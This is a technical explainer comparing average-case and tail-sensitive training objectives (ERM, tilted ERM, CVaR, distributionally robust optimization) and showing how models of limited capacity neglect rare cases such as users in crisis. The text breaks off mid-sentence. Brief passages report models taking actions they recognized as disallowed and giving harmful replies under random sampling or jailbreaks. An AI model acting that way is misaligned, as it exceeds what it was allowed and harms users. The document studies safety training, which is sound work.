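# Average-case and tail-sensitive training objectives, and what models of limited capacity neglect

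## What an average hides when a model cannot learn everything

For each training example, a formula compares a machine-learning model's output with the desired one and produces a number, the loss, which is higher when the output is worse. Training adjusts the model to lower the losses, but a change that lowers some often raises others. Developers therefore need a training objective, a rule that combines all the losses into one number to minimize. The usual objective is the plain average, and training on it is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Tail-sensitive objectives give high-loss examples or groups more weight than the average does. The choice of objective matters most when a model cannot learn everything in its data, because it helps determine what the model fails to learn.

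Consider a chatbot that a developer trains on a million examples, each a user's message paired with a good reply. In a hundred of them the user shows signs of psychosis or mania, and the good reply avoids feeding the delusion and points toward help. The proportion is close to life. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts possible signs of such an emergency at 0.01% of messages, or a hundred in a million. (That estimate covers messages in use; the share in training data could be higher or lower.)

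A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the next word in the example. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and about 10 if it was one in 22,000. We can compare three ways that training might turn out, assuming the loss on ordinary replies averages 2.

| Result of training | Loss on 999,900 ordinary examples | Loss on 100 rare examples | Average loss |
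|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect on the rare examples | 2.000 | 0 | 1.9998 |
| Complete failure on the rare examples | 2.000 | 10 | 2.0008 |
| Complete failure on the rare examples, slightly better elsewhere | 1.998 | 10 | 1.9988 |

Complete failure on the hundred raises the average by 0.001, or 0.05 percent. ERM selects the model in the last row, although that model fails every user in distress and is only 0.1 percent better at everything else. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023) note in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* that ERM does poorly when average performance is a bad proxy for what one wants. Their alternative, tilted ERM, has a parameter that adjusts the objective between the average loss and the single largest loss.

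The same dilution happens during training. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. At each step the training software takes a batch of examples, uses the gradient to find the direction in which small changes to the parameters would lower the batch's loss fastest, and moves the parameters slightly that way. With random batches of 1,000, about nine steps in ten contain none of the hundred rare examples. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), states that the expected gradient from a rare fact is proportional to the fact's frequency. Updates from a rare fact are infrequent and irregular, and updates from more common material often overwrite them. An example that the model gets badly wrong does produce a large update when it appears, but whether the change lasts depends partly on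 how much spare capacity the model has.

An average over examples is also an average over kinds of example. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats a class like "images of birds" as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species, close-ups, birds in foliage and birds in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, and they need not match any category a person would name. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) similarly writes the loss on a mixture of tasks as L = π₁ℓ₁ + π₂ℓ₂ + …, where π is a task's share of the data and ℓ is the model's loss on that task. For the chatbot, the two terms are 0.9999 × 2 and 0.0001 × 10, and neither includes a measure of harm.

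### Capacity and the reasons a model fails

A model with enough capacity to fit all its training data would mostly avoid this problem. Feldman observes that image classifiers typically fit 95 to 100% of their training examples, and a model that fits them all has a low loss on the rare ones too, whichever objective its developers chose. Large language models differ because their training data far exceed what they can store.

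Capacity is how much a trained model can store about its data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) defines it in bits, as the most information that a given training procedure can leave in a model about any training set. To measure it, the researchers trained small GPT-style models on strings of random tokens (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). Random strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them. As the dataset grew, the amount stored rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the mean only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

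Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, around 7 terabytes of text. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds at that size, the model can store 3.6 gigabytes, about 1/2,000 the size of the text. This ratio overstates how much the model must lose, because text is full of regularities and nobody needs a verbatim copy, but much of the detail is still lost. Theorists often measure capacity in features instead, the distinct properties of the input that a model tracks, as Huang and colleagues do in their mathematical model.

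Capacity still limits how many facts today's much larger models can learn. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of the parameter count (R² = 0.91). Newer models did not store detectably more obscure facts than older models with the same number of parameters. Li's explanation is that each model has a frequency cutoff, memorizing facts above it and missing those below it.

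That result may not carry over to behaviour because, as Li points out, skills can be compressed in a way that isolated facts can't. A model has to store the year a minor museum opened because it can't deduce it, whereas better training methods fit more skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, into fewer parameters. A safety behaviour could resemble either. Declining to help build a bomb probably takes a general pattern that a small model can hold, but recognizing an unusual presentation of mania in a language with little training text probably takes a good deal of stored detail.

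When a model fails on a rare case, there are three possible reasons:

- The model cannot represent the solution. No setting of its parameters gives the right answers.
- The model saw too little data to determine what the right answers are.
- A workable setting exists and the data would suffice to find it, but training spent the capacity on other things that lowered the average loss more.

Data shortages are common in long-tailed datasets. In Feldman's example of 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, with each subpopulation's frequency inversely proportional to its rank, about 17% of the samples are the only one from their subpopulation. Misallocated capacity is less obvious, and Huang and colleagues designed their study to examine it. They built a mixture of tasks that every model in the comparison was able to learn, so a failure could not be explained by a model's inability to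 represent a solution. The smaller models still did badly on the rare and complex tasks.

Huang and colleagues also give a criterion for telling a shortage of data from a shortage of size. A smaller model is merely undertrained if, with unlimited data, it would reach the loss that a large model reaches on a finite budget. If its loss would stay higher however much data it saw, only a larger model can close the gap. For a single rare task, an experimenter can also run a simpler check by training the same model on that task alone. If the model still fails with plenty of data, this suggests that it cannot represent the task. If it succeeds but keeps failing when trained on the mixture, this suggests that tasks are competing for capacity. Huang and colleagues regard the three explanations as complementary, and a real failure may well have more than one cause.

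Changing the training objective can redirect capacity by reweighting the losses, so it bears directly on the third reason. It cannot make an impossible solution possible, and giving a few examples more weight does not add the variety that more examples would. The frequency below which a model fails to learn an item also depends on the model's size, and *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) relates the two by a power law.

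### Three meanings of "tail"

Researchers use "tail" to mean rare inputs, high-loss examples, or improbable outputs for a given input, and these three groups overlap less than one might expect.

Rare inputs can be easy. A model that has learned addition gets the sum of two six-digit numbers right even if that sum never appeared in its training data. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) gives a subtler example from face detection. A watermelon has the elliptical outline of a face and something like eyes, but no nose or mouth, and such images are rare. A detector learns what eyes, noses and mouths look like from typical examples, and may then need comparatively few unusual ones to learn exactly what counts as a face.

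Common inputs can be hard to predict, and some remain hard however much a model is trained. "My name is" is a very common phrase, but no model can reliably predict which name follows. If a thousand names were equally likely, the lowest achievable average loss on that word would be 6.9, far above the 2 of the chatbot's ordinary replies. Errors in the data also raise the loss. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) lists three separate sources of difficulty, all of which can produce a high loss: an example may have a wrong label, come from a rare subpopulation, or belong to a group that needs a more complex rule or more data than the rest.

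Objectives that prioritize examples by their individual loss have a problem here, because they emphasize typing errors and unpredictable names as well as the user in distress. A better algorithm cannot always separate these cases. Feldman shows that a single sample is not enough to tell whether it comes from an uncommon subpopulation worth learning or is an outlier so rare that learning it brings almost no benefit.

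Improbable outputs are a separate matter, because a chatbot normally draws its reply at random and can answer the same message differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. With the most likely next word at every step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Across 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the randomness from the reply and varies the prompt, so its probabilities concern inputs only.

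A failure rate per interaction combines how often a situation arises with how often the model fails in it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) reports that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions in internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions that they appeared to recognize as disallowed. That rate could come from a few unusual situations that reliably bring out the behaviour, or from ordinary situations that very rarely do.

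"Rare behaviour" can mean behaviour that few training examples call for or behaviour that few of a model's outputs show. The difference is large for training objectives, and a remedy for one kind may not help with the other. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a common question one time in ten thousand and good replies otherwise. Moving the harmful reply's probability to the good replies would lower the loss on that example by only about 0.0001, so fixing the problem would barely change the average loss. Because the example's loss is already low, an objective that focuses on high-loss examples would also miss the problem.

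### Rarity and severity

Rarity is how often something happens, and severity is how much harm it does when it happens. Eshra and colleagues separate the two by choosing a severity scale (in one of their tests, the length of a runaway reply) and estimating the probability that a reply reaches each level on it. Training loss measures how poorly the model predicted a text, not how severe an error would be. Most rare items in a training set are trivia, and a model that forgets a minor museum's opening year does little damage. But frequency and loss alone may not distinguish that fact from a message from a user in crisis. OpenAI describes conversations with users in crisis in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) as "uncommon, but critically important to get right".

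A behaviour that is rare in training can also matter a great deal in deployment, because a deployed model handles far more queries. Angell and colleagues calculate that if a model receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, it produces one harmful output a day on average. People send language models billions of queries a day, and at that rate each billion would produce a thousand harmful outputs. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, add that the mix of inputs may change after training. Inputs that hardly ever occurred in training can become common by accident or because someone looks for them, as people do when they write jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). An input's frequency in training is therefore a rather poor guide to its frequency in deployment.

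OpenAI's 2025 figures show how an overall average can hide a large change. On a test of more than a thousand mental-health conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable replies from 27% to 92%. These rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Even if the whole gain carried over to the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania, the share of acceptable replies across all messages would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

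OpenAI got this improvement by working on the training material and the evaluation. Clinicians wrote ideal replies and rated the model's replies, and the company trained the model further. This approach is a serious alternative to changing the objective. Showing each of the hundred rare examples fifty times gives them fifty times the weight under a plain average, but someone must first think to look for them. Tail-sensitive objectives may make it possible to find neglected cases by their losses, or by the losses of the groups they belong to, without a person naming each case in advance.

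Are safety-relevant behaviours that are rare in the training data better protected by an average-case objective, perhaps over a better mix of data, or by one that gives more weight to the worst cases? The most direct test would be to train the same model on the same data under each objective and count failures on the rare behaviour. Researchers have made such comparisons for image and text classifiers with known subpopulations, and have applied the methods to language-model pretraining, preference training and reinforcement learning. The mathematics of each objective is also relevant because it determines which examples gain weight and how much. Theory and experiments on model size address what a limited model fails to learn in the first place. Compression provides further evidence, since pruning a finished model or storing it at lower precision reduces its capacity, and developers can observe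 which behaviours are lost first. Failures too rare to appear in any ordinary test have to be studied through statistical estimates of their probability.

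## How each objective weights the training examples

The gradient of each common training objective is a weighted sum of the gradients of individual examples. The objectives differ in how they set the weights. The weights add up to one, so one example can gain weight only if others lose it.

### Averages, tilts and tails

Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on example i, out of N examples, and ∇ℓᵢ the gradient of that loss. ERM minimizes

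(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ

and its gradient is Σ (1/N) ∇ℓᵢ, so every example has weight 1/N. Suppose there are four examples with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3. ERM gives each a weight of 0.25. (The last example may still move the parameters most, because badly predicted examples tend to have larger gradients.)

Tilted ERM, or TERM, minimizes

(1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(tℓᵢ)]

By the chain rule, the weight of example i in the gradient is exp(tℓᵢ) / Σ exp(tℓⱼ). With t = 1, the loss of 3 contributes e³ ≈ 20.1 to the denominator and each loss of 0.1 contributes about 1.1, so the example with loss 3 has a weight of 20.1/23.4, or 0.86. With t = −1, its weight falls to 0.02, and it has almost no effect on training. The ratio of two examples' weights is exp(t × the difference between their losses), so the weights depend only on these differences.

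TERM approaches the average loss as t goes to zero, the largest loss as t goes to infinity, and the smallest loss as t goes to minus infinity. For small t, it is approximately the average loss plus t/2 times the variance of the losses, so a small positive t penalizes uneven performance. In *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020) prove that raising t from zero never lowers the average loss of the solution and never raises its largest loss. The proof covers generalized linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, but not neural networks, although tilting also worked in their experiments with neural networks. Large values of t make the objective harder to optimize because its curvature grows in proportion to t, so training has to take smaller steps. In their later paper, Li and colleagues report that their solvers took no more than two to three times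 as long as ERM.

CVaR is the mean loss over the worst share α of the examples. Computing it directly means sorting the whole dataset by loss, but it has a second, variational form that avoids the sorting:

CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/(αN)) Σ max(ℓᵢ − η, 0) }

Here η is a threshold, and only losses above it count. For the four examples with α = 1/2, the best threshold is 0.1, and the formula gives 0.1 + ½ × 2.9 = 1.55, which is the mean of 3 and 0.1. With α = 1/4, any threshold from 0.1 to 3 gives a value of 3. Training can adjust η along with the model's parameters. Examples above the threshold have weight 1/(αN), examples below it have zero weight, and examples exactly at the threshold share the remaining weight.

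| Objective | Weight on each loss of 0.1 | Weight on the loss of 3 | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| TERM, t = −1 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| ERM | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| TERM, t = 1 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.77 |
| TERM, t = 2 | 0.003 | 0.99 | 2.31 |
| CVaR, worst quarter | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Very small tails are a practical problem because training uses batches of data. In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) analyse the shortcut of computing CVaR within each random batch. Their bound on the resulting error shrinks like 1/√(αn), where n is the batch size, and in their experiments the error was usually small even for batches of little more than ten. But targeting the chatbot's hundred rare examples in a million would require an α of 0.0001. A batch of 1,000 would then contain 0.1 tail examples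 on average, and all its weight would go to the single highest loss. Since most batches would contain no rare example, most steps would train the model on ordinary examples that happen to be hard. Levy and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of gradient computations must grow in proportion to 1/α.

### The worst case over reweighted datasets

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) makes the weights part of the problem. It solves

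min over θ, max over q in U, of Σ qᵢℓᵢ(θ)

where θ stands for the model's parameters, q is a set of weights that add up to one, and U is the set of weightings that the developer wants to guard against. To compute the gradient, Levy and colleagues find the weights q* that make the weighted loss largest, hold them fixed, and take Σ qᵢ* ∇ℓᵢ. The choice of U determines the rule:

- If U contains every weighting with no weight above 1/(αN), the result is CVaR.
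- A chi-square ball contains the weightings with (1/2N) Σ (Nqᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ. The worst-case weights are proportional to max(ℓᵢ − η, 0) for some threshold η, so they rise linearly with the loss. With ρ = 0.5, the loss of 3 in the example has weight 0.68.
- A KL ball contains the weightings with Σ qᵢ log(Nqᵢ) ≤ ρ. That sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the weights are from uniform. The worst-case weights are proportional to exp(tℓᵢ), with t depending on ρ and the current losses.

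The exponential weights of the KL ball are those of TERM, and the connection is exact if a penalty replaces the limit ρ. Consider the weights that maximize

Σ qᵢℓᵢ − (1/t) Σ qᵢ log(Nqᵢ)

for some positive t. Setting the derivative for each qᵢ equal to a common constant gives log(Nqᵢ) = tℓᵢ + c, so qᵢ is proportional to exp(tℓᵢ). Because the weights add up to one, c must equal −tR, where R is the TERM objective. The penalty term is then Σ qᵢ(ℓᵢ − R), or Σ qᵢℓᵢ − R, and subtracting it from Σ qᵢℓᵢ leaves R. In the four-example case with t = 1, the weighted loss is 2.59, the penalty is 0.82, and the difference is the 1.77 in the table.

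TERM with a positive tilt t is DRO with a penalty on the KL divergence from uniform weights, with coefficient 1/t. Because TERM fixes the tilt, this divergence varies during training. DRO over a KL ball fixes the divergence instead, so the tilt varies. With a negative tilt, the maximum over weights becomes a minimum, so TERM optimizes for a favourable reweighting of the data.

These objectives can protect a group of examples without anyone knowing which examples belong to it. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that if every group makes up at least a share α of the data, the average loss of the worst group is at most the CVaR at α, because no group that large can have a higher average loss than the worst fraction α of the examples. A chi-square ball with ρ = ½(1/α − 1)² gives a looser bound. Both guarantees can be nearly useless if the worst examples overlap little with the groups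 that matter.

### Group DRO, step by step

If developers know which group each example belongs to, they can consider only mixtures of groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give a reason for doing so: a ball around the training data can include implausible distributions, and guarding against those makes a model too pessimistic. Group DRO minimizes the largest group loss,

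min over θ, max over g, of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in group g. An equivalent form maximizes Σ q_g L_g over group weights q_g, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Each example in a group of n_g examples has weight q_g/n_g.

Moving all the weight to whichever group is currently worst would make training lurch from group to group. Sagawa and colleagues instead change the weights gradually:

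1. Start with initial parameters and a weight for each group.
2. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it, or in practice a batch.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η_q is a small step size.
4. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
5. Move the parameters against the example's gradient, by a distance proportional to the group's new weight.
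6. Return to step 2.

*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that updates every group at every step and starts from the groups' shares of the data. If the example with a loss of 3 is its own group among the four examples, its weight starts at the ERM value of 0.25. With η_q at 0.1 and constant losses, the weight reaches 0.86 after ten steps and 0.99 after twenty, which are the TERM weights for t = 1 and t = 2. Each step multiplies a group's weight by an exponential of its loss, so group DRO weights depend on the sum of a group's past losses, and the effective tilt grows for as long as one group's loss stays above the others. In real training, the neglected group's loss falls as its weight rises. If that loss drops below the others, their weights start to recover.

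For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error of the averaged parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps. The procedure takes less than 5 percent longer than ordinary training. They also propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes, because training loss tends to understate test loss most for small groups. The gains in worst-group accuracy are large on some benchmarks, but they depend on preventing the model from fitting all its training data.

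### When a minimax solution is an ordinary average on other data

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ. Its loss is θ² on a majority group that makes up 99% of the data, and (θ − 1)² on the minority group. ERM gives θ = 0.01, with a loss of 0.98 on the minority. Group DRO gives θ = 0.5, with a loss of 0.25 on both groups. ERM also gives θ = 0.5 if the developer resamples the data so that both groups are the same size.

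This holds generally when the losses are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the loss curve never passes below it. Sagawa and colleagues prove that a minimax solution then also minimizes the average loss on some reweighted dataset. Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) proves a weaker result. Any local minimum of the worst-group loss is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of the groups, meaning that the gradient of that average loss is zero there.

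However, a stationary point can be a maximum. Słowik and Bottou's example is essentially two groups with losses tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), which flatten as they rise. The worst-group loss is lowest at w = 0, where both losses are 0.76. If w moves to 1, one loss rises only to 0.96 while the other falls to 0, so their average drops from 0.76 to 0.48. Training on an equal mixture therefore moves w away from 0, lowering one group's loss and raising the other's. Sagawa and colleagues have a similar example in which the minimax solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0. Such cases may be relevant to a model that lacks the capacity to do two tasks well.

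Słowik and Bottou think this is unlikely in large networks, because the loss surface along typical training paths is almost flat apart from a few directions that curve upward. Also, the algorithms just described, which alternate between updating weights and parameters, cannot settle at such a minimax solution. They conclude that running such an algorithm is not substantially different in practice from minimizing the average over a well-chosen mixture. Sagawa and colleagues reply, in effect, that someone has to find the mixture. The right weights depend on the minimax solution itself, and common guesses such as inverse group size can be wrong. Much of group DRO's practical value therefore seems to be that it finds weights a developer would otherwise have to guess.

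The equivalence also runs in the other direction. Słowik and Bottou show that any local minimum of an average over groups is a local minimum of a calibrated DRO problem,

min over θ, max over g, of L_g(θ) − r_g

for suitable constants r_g. Every choice of data mixture thus corresponds to a judgment about how much loss is acceptable in each group. Plain group DRO sets all the constants equal, which is a judgment too.

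### Weighting by harm

If a developer knows how harmful each error would be, there is a more direct approach. Let sᵢ be the harm of an error on example i. Severity-weighted ERM minimizes

Σ sᵢℓᵢ / Σ sᵢ

and gives each example a weight of sᵢ/Σ sⱼ. This is still an average, with the harm included. To the extent that loss tracks the chance of an error, it already states the goal of minimizing expected harm, and there is no obvious reason to put extra emphasis on the tail.

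In the chatbot example, plain ERM selected the model that failed all hundred users in distress, because that model's loss was 0.002 lower on each ordinary example. The ranking reverses if an error with a user in distress counts more than twice as much as an ordinary error, and few people would put the ratio as low as two. At a ratio of 10,000, the hundred examples with users in distress have half the total weight.

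Severity weighting has other advantages. It gives no extra weight to harmless typing errors, however badly the model predicts them. It can also raise the weight of a dangerous case whose loss is only moderate, which a tail-sensitive objective might not do. And it works with standard training software, by resampling the data or multiplying each example's loss by its weight.

Severity weights require someone to identify the harmful cases and put a number on each. A developer who has never thought of mania in an under-resourced language will give those examples a weight of 1, and the model will be as likely to neglect them as under plain ERM. Tail-sensitive objectives don't require such a list, and their weights adjust during training, whereas severity weights stay the same even if the model starts to neglect a group that the developer considered safe.

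DRO can be read as severity weighting by a developer who knows only that no example matters more than 1/α times as much as the average one. Minimizing the worst weighted loss over all severities within that limit is the same as minimizing CVaR at α. For α = 0.0001, any given example could matter 10,000 times as much as the average. This is cautious, but it assumes that the harm always falls on the examples with the highest losses, which is often untrue.

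Developers with rough estimates of severity can combine the approaches, for instance by multiplying each example's loss by its estimated severity before applying a tilt. But if the estimates are reasonably good, a harm-weighted average looks like the better objective. The case for a tail-sensitive objective is strongest when harmful cases are unidentified and likely to have high losses.

### High losses that training cannot lower

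The main objection to tail-sensitive objectives is that they also put weight on wrong labels and unpredictable outcomes. This weight is at best wasted, and fitting a wrong label teaches the model an error.

The problem remains when developers use groups. In the one-parameter example, suppose the minority's outcomes are noisy, which adds 0.5 to its loss whatever the model does. The worst-group solution moves from θ = 0.5 to θ = 0.75, and the minority's weight in the equivalent mixture rises from 0.5 to 0.75. This raises the majority's loss without reducing the noise. Słowik and Bottou describe a realistic version, in which one group's images come from bad cameras. Plain DRO then amounts to optimizing for that group alone, which improves performance slightly on that group and makes it massively worse everywhere else.

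For the chatbot, suppose that one ordinary example in a hundred has an unavoidable loss of 10. CVaR over the worst 0.01% then no longer separates the good model from the bad one. It is about 10 whether or not the model fails the hundred users in distress, because about ten thousand ordinary examples already have losses that high.

Zhai and colleagues looked for this effect in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. On the original data, both CVaR and chi-square DRO had lower accuracy than ERM and fluctuated sharply during training. The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. On the remaining data, both methods performed well and were stable. The researchers also flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, which is a stronger test because removing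 hard examples could have made the task easier in other ways. ERM was barely affected, but both DRO methods again became worse and less stable.

The same trouble appears with language models. In *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to imitate three expert models, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. They first used plain group DRO to divide the training between the domains. The worst domain changed 52 times in 145 steps, mostly because of noise in the estimates. A brief spike in the code loss, to about 30 times its usual level, raised the weight on code from 0.30 to 0.56. The weight stayed high to the end of training, even after code had stopped being the worst domain, because the algorithm adds up past losses and nothing in the update removes an old spike.

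**Subtracting the unavoidable part.** One reply is to measure each group's loss against the best that the model could achieve on it. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, minimize the worst regret, where

regret on g = L_g(θ) − the lowest L_g that any model in the class can reach

Their example has two data sources. One always produces 0.1, and the other is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1. The model has to predict both with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, under squared loss.

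| Prediction | Loss on constant source | Loss on coin | Regret on constant source | Regret on coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

DRO selects 0.6 over 0.3 because 0.6 has the lower worst-case loss (0.26 versus 0.29), although 0.3 is far better on the constant source and almost as good on the coin. Both worst-case losses come from the coin, and most of the coin's loss is noise. Regret subtracts the best achievable loss on each source, which removes this noise, so minimizing the worst regret selects 0.3.

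Regret can also mislead. Agarwal and Zhang give a second case in which one candidate has a loss of 0 on the first distribution and 1 on the second, perhaps because it overfits. A second candidate has losses of 0.5 and 0.9, and a third has a loss slightly above 0.5 on the first distribution and 0.4 on the second. Most people would pick the third candidate, as DRO does. The regret criterion picks the second, because it measures losses on the first distribution against the unattractive first candidate's loss of 0, which is an unrealistic standard.

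To estimate the best achievable loss, Słowik and Bottou recommend training the model on each group by itself and using the resulting losses as the constants r_g in calibrated DRO. If the model does badly on a group even when trained on it alone, they advise against using DRO until the developer has found out why. Chen and colleagues avoid separate training runs by measuring how far the model's performance on each domain has fallen from its best so far. They also clip spikes and shift weight only when differences clearly exceed the noise. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model ranked first on most of their six benchmarks. But measuring the fall in performance gives no extra protection to a behaviour that the model never began to learn, because its performance there has not fallen.

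No version of regret works well for single examples. A flexible model trained on one example can memorize it, so the example's lowest achievable loss is zero even if its label is wrong.

**Discarding the highest losses.** Zhai and colleagues propose DORO, a remedy that needs no groups. In each batch, it drops the fraction ε of examples with the highest losses and applies CVaR or chi-square DRO to the rest. On CelebA, where the task is to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, accuracy on the worst of 16 groups was 53.9% with ERM, 66.4% with CVaR and 72.2% with the DORO version of CVaR. On a set of online comments labeled for toxicity, worst-group accuracy was 64.6%, 63.9% and 68.0%, respectively. These figures are optimistic for all the methods, because the researchers used group labels to decide which version of each model to keep. They found no satisfactory way to choose without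 them.

DORO assumes that the highest losses are mostly noise, which is dangerous for very rare behaviours. With ε = 1/4, it would discard the loss of 3 from the four examples and train on the other three. On CelebA, where the smallest group was about 0.008 of the data, the best ε was 0.005. In the chatbot's data, the same ε would remove the 5,000 worst examples in every million, which could easily include all hundred users in distress. Zhai and colleagues' guarantee for the worst group also weakens as groups shrink. It includes a term proportional to √ε/α, which for α = 0.0001 and ε = 0.005 is about 2,000 times the bound on the typical size of the losses. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

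A negative tilt is a gentler way of discounting high losses. Li and colleagues tested t = −2 on predicting the activity of chemical compounds after replacing 80% of the training targets with random numbers. The typical prediction error was 1.68, compared with 4.74 for ERM and 1.04 for a model trained only on the clean examples. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) proves bounds on the average loss on new data after negatively tilted training with noisy outliers. These bounds do not guarantee a low loss on a rare group.

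Li and colleagues also combine a negative tilt τ within each group with a positive tilt t across groups. Suppose ten training examples show users in distress. Nine have a loss of 1, and the tenth has a wrong label and a loss of 8. With τ = −1, the mislabelled example has about 0.0001 of the weight within the group, and the group's tilted loss is 1.1, compared with an average loss of 1.7. The positive tilt across groups can then raise the weight of the whole group without raising the mislabelled example's share of it. The developer must first have recognized that the ten examples belong together.

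## Theory of which features a limited model keeps

The weights in an objective determine which examples most influence the parameters. When capacity is limited, what the trained model can do also depends on how much each ability lowers the loss and how much capacity it uses. Two theories describe this dependence for ERM, one measuring capacity in features and the other in bits. They give much the same rule, which extends easily to tail-sensitive objectives.

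### Ranking features by utility

Huang and colleagues analyse a linear network whose narrow layer compresses the input, a list of random numbers, into N numbers that all tasks share. Each task depends on certain features, which are weighted sums of the input numbers, and different tasks depend on entirely separate features. Each task has its own readout, which reconstructs its features from the N shared numbers. The layer's width N is the only limit on capacity. Task k makes up a share πₖ of the data. Its feature j has importance λₖⱼ, which is the squared error that the network makes on the task by ignoring that feature completely.

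The result follows in three steps:

1. Let cₖⱼ be the fraction of a feature that survives the compression, from 0 for a lost feature to 1 for one kept whole. With the best possible readout, the loss on task k is ℓₖ = Σⱼ λₖⱼ(1 − cₖⱼ).
2. The average loss is Σ πₖℓₖ, which equals Σ πₖλₖⱼ − Σ πₖλₖⱼcₖⱼ. The first sum is fixed, so ERM makes the second as large as possible.
3. N numbers can carry at most N whole features, so the fractions cₖⱼ add up to at most N. The best choice is c = 1 for the N features with the largest πₖλₖⱼ and c = 0 for the rest, because moving capacity to a feature lower in the ranking would raise the loss.

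The product πₖλₖⱼ is the feature's utility, its frequency times its importance. A network trained on the average keeps the N features with the highest utility, and its loss on each task is the total importance of the features that missed the cut. (Huang and colleagues prove the third step with Ky Fan's maximum principle, a theorem about eigenvalues.)

More training does not change this outcome. Suppose the network keeps only common features, the weakest of which has utility μ, and training rotates the part of the layer that represents this weakest feature by an angle θ toward a rare feature with utility u. The average loss changes by (μ − u) sin²θ. If u is less than μ, any such rotation raises the loss, and further training reverses it. The network stably represents the rare feature only if it is wide enough that its weakest common feature has lower utility than the rare one.

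The order in which a model keeps features depends on importance as well as frequency, so a very important feature of a rare task can outrank a minor feature of a common one. Suppose the importance of a task's features falls as 1/j², as in Huang and colleagues' main simulations, and one task is a hundred times as frequent as another. The common task's tenth feature then has the same utility as the rare task's first. The model keeps one feature of the rare task for every ten of the common task, because the number it keeps is proportional to the square root of the task's frequency. At the frequency of the chatbot's users in distress, one in ten thousand, the ratio would be about a hundred to one. Features of complex tasks also rank lower, because the same total importance is spread over more features and each has less utility.

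### The threshold frequency for facts

*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* applies the same reasoning to a dataset of facts mixed into web text, measuring model capacity in bits. The mixing ratio r is the dataset's share of the training data, so a fact with frequency p within the dataset has overall frequency rp.

A person's birth year, drawn from 128 equally likely years, takes 7 bits to store. Knowing it lowers the loss (measured in base-2 logarithms) by 7 bits each time it comes up. A fact that takes twice as many bits to store would lower the loss by twice as much. Each bit the model uses to store a fact therefore lowers the average loss by rp, whatever the fact's length.

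Web text offers diminishing returns instead. The researchers assume that the lowest loss a model can reach on it with M bits is C + A/M^α, where C is the unavoidable part and A and α are constants. One more bit then lowers that loss by αA/M^(α+1), which shrinks as M grows. Minimizing the average loss is now a knapsack problem, in which the best way to fill limited space with divisible goods is to take whatever has the highest value per unit. The model should store a fact only if

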